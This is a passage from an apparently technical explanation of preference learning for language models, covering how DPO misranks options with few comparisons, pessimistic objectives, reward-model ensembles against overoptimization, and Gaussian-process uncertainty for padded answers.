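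Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two errors that come from having few comparisons for an option. A poor option can look good because it happened to win, and a good one can look bad because it happened to lose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option whose reward is one unit lower still wins 27% of the time. They construct examples of both errors with three options and rewards between 0 and 1. In one example, the starting policy is already the best available, but DPO and several related methods make it worse by more than 0.1 with a probability of at least about 10%.

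Pessimism addresses only the first of these errors. It usually guarantees that the learned policy will do about as well as the best policy with good coverage in the data, which is little help if the best answers are rare there. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore combine a pessimistic objective with a rule that gradually reduces the influence of untrustworthy labels, so that one unlucky comparison cannot override the starting policy. Their method scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chatbot answers.

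The ensemble experiments also show that more caution is not always better. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall than their other rules, and that the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Coste and colleagues needed the cautious rules to stop overoptimization with noisy labels, but they too warn that the minimum can reduce performance. A pessimistic policy seldom produces answers whose reward is uncertain, so new comparisons of its outputs would rarely reduce that uncertainty. Asking people about the uncertain answers would require some labels and could recover the lost reward.

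### Comparison with a Gaussian process

Unlike ensembles, a GP with an RBF kernel is sensitive to distance from the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest Chu and Ghahramani's GP method as one direction for future work. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the padded answer is at a distance of 2 from the nearest training answer, whose reward is 2. The GP predicts a reward of 0.27 for the padded answer, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so it would rank the familiar answer higher even without a penalty for uncertainty.

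For text, however, the distance must be computed from features, usually those of a pretrained language model. If these features barely change with padding, the distance may be 0.2 instead of 2. The GP then predicts 1.96 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true reward is 0, the prediction is off by about ten standard deviations, and the error is no easier to detect from the variance than it was from the agreement of the three reward models.
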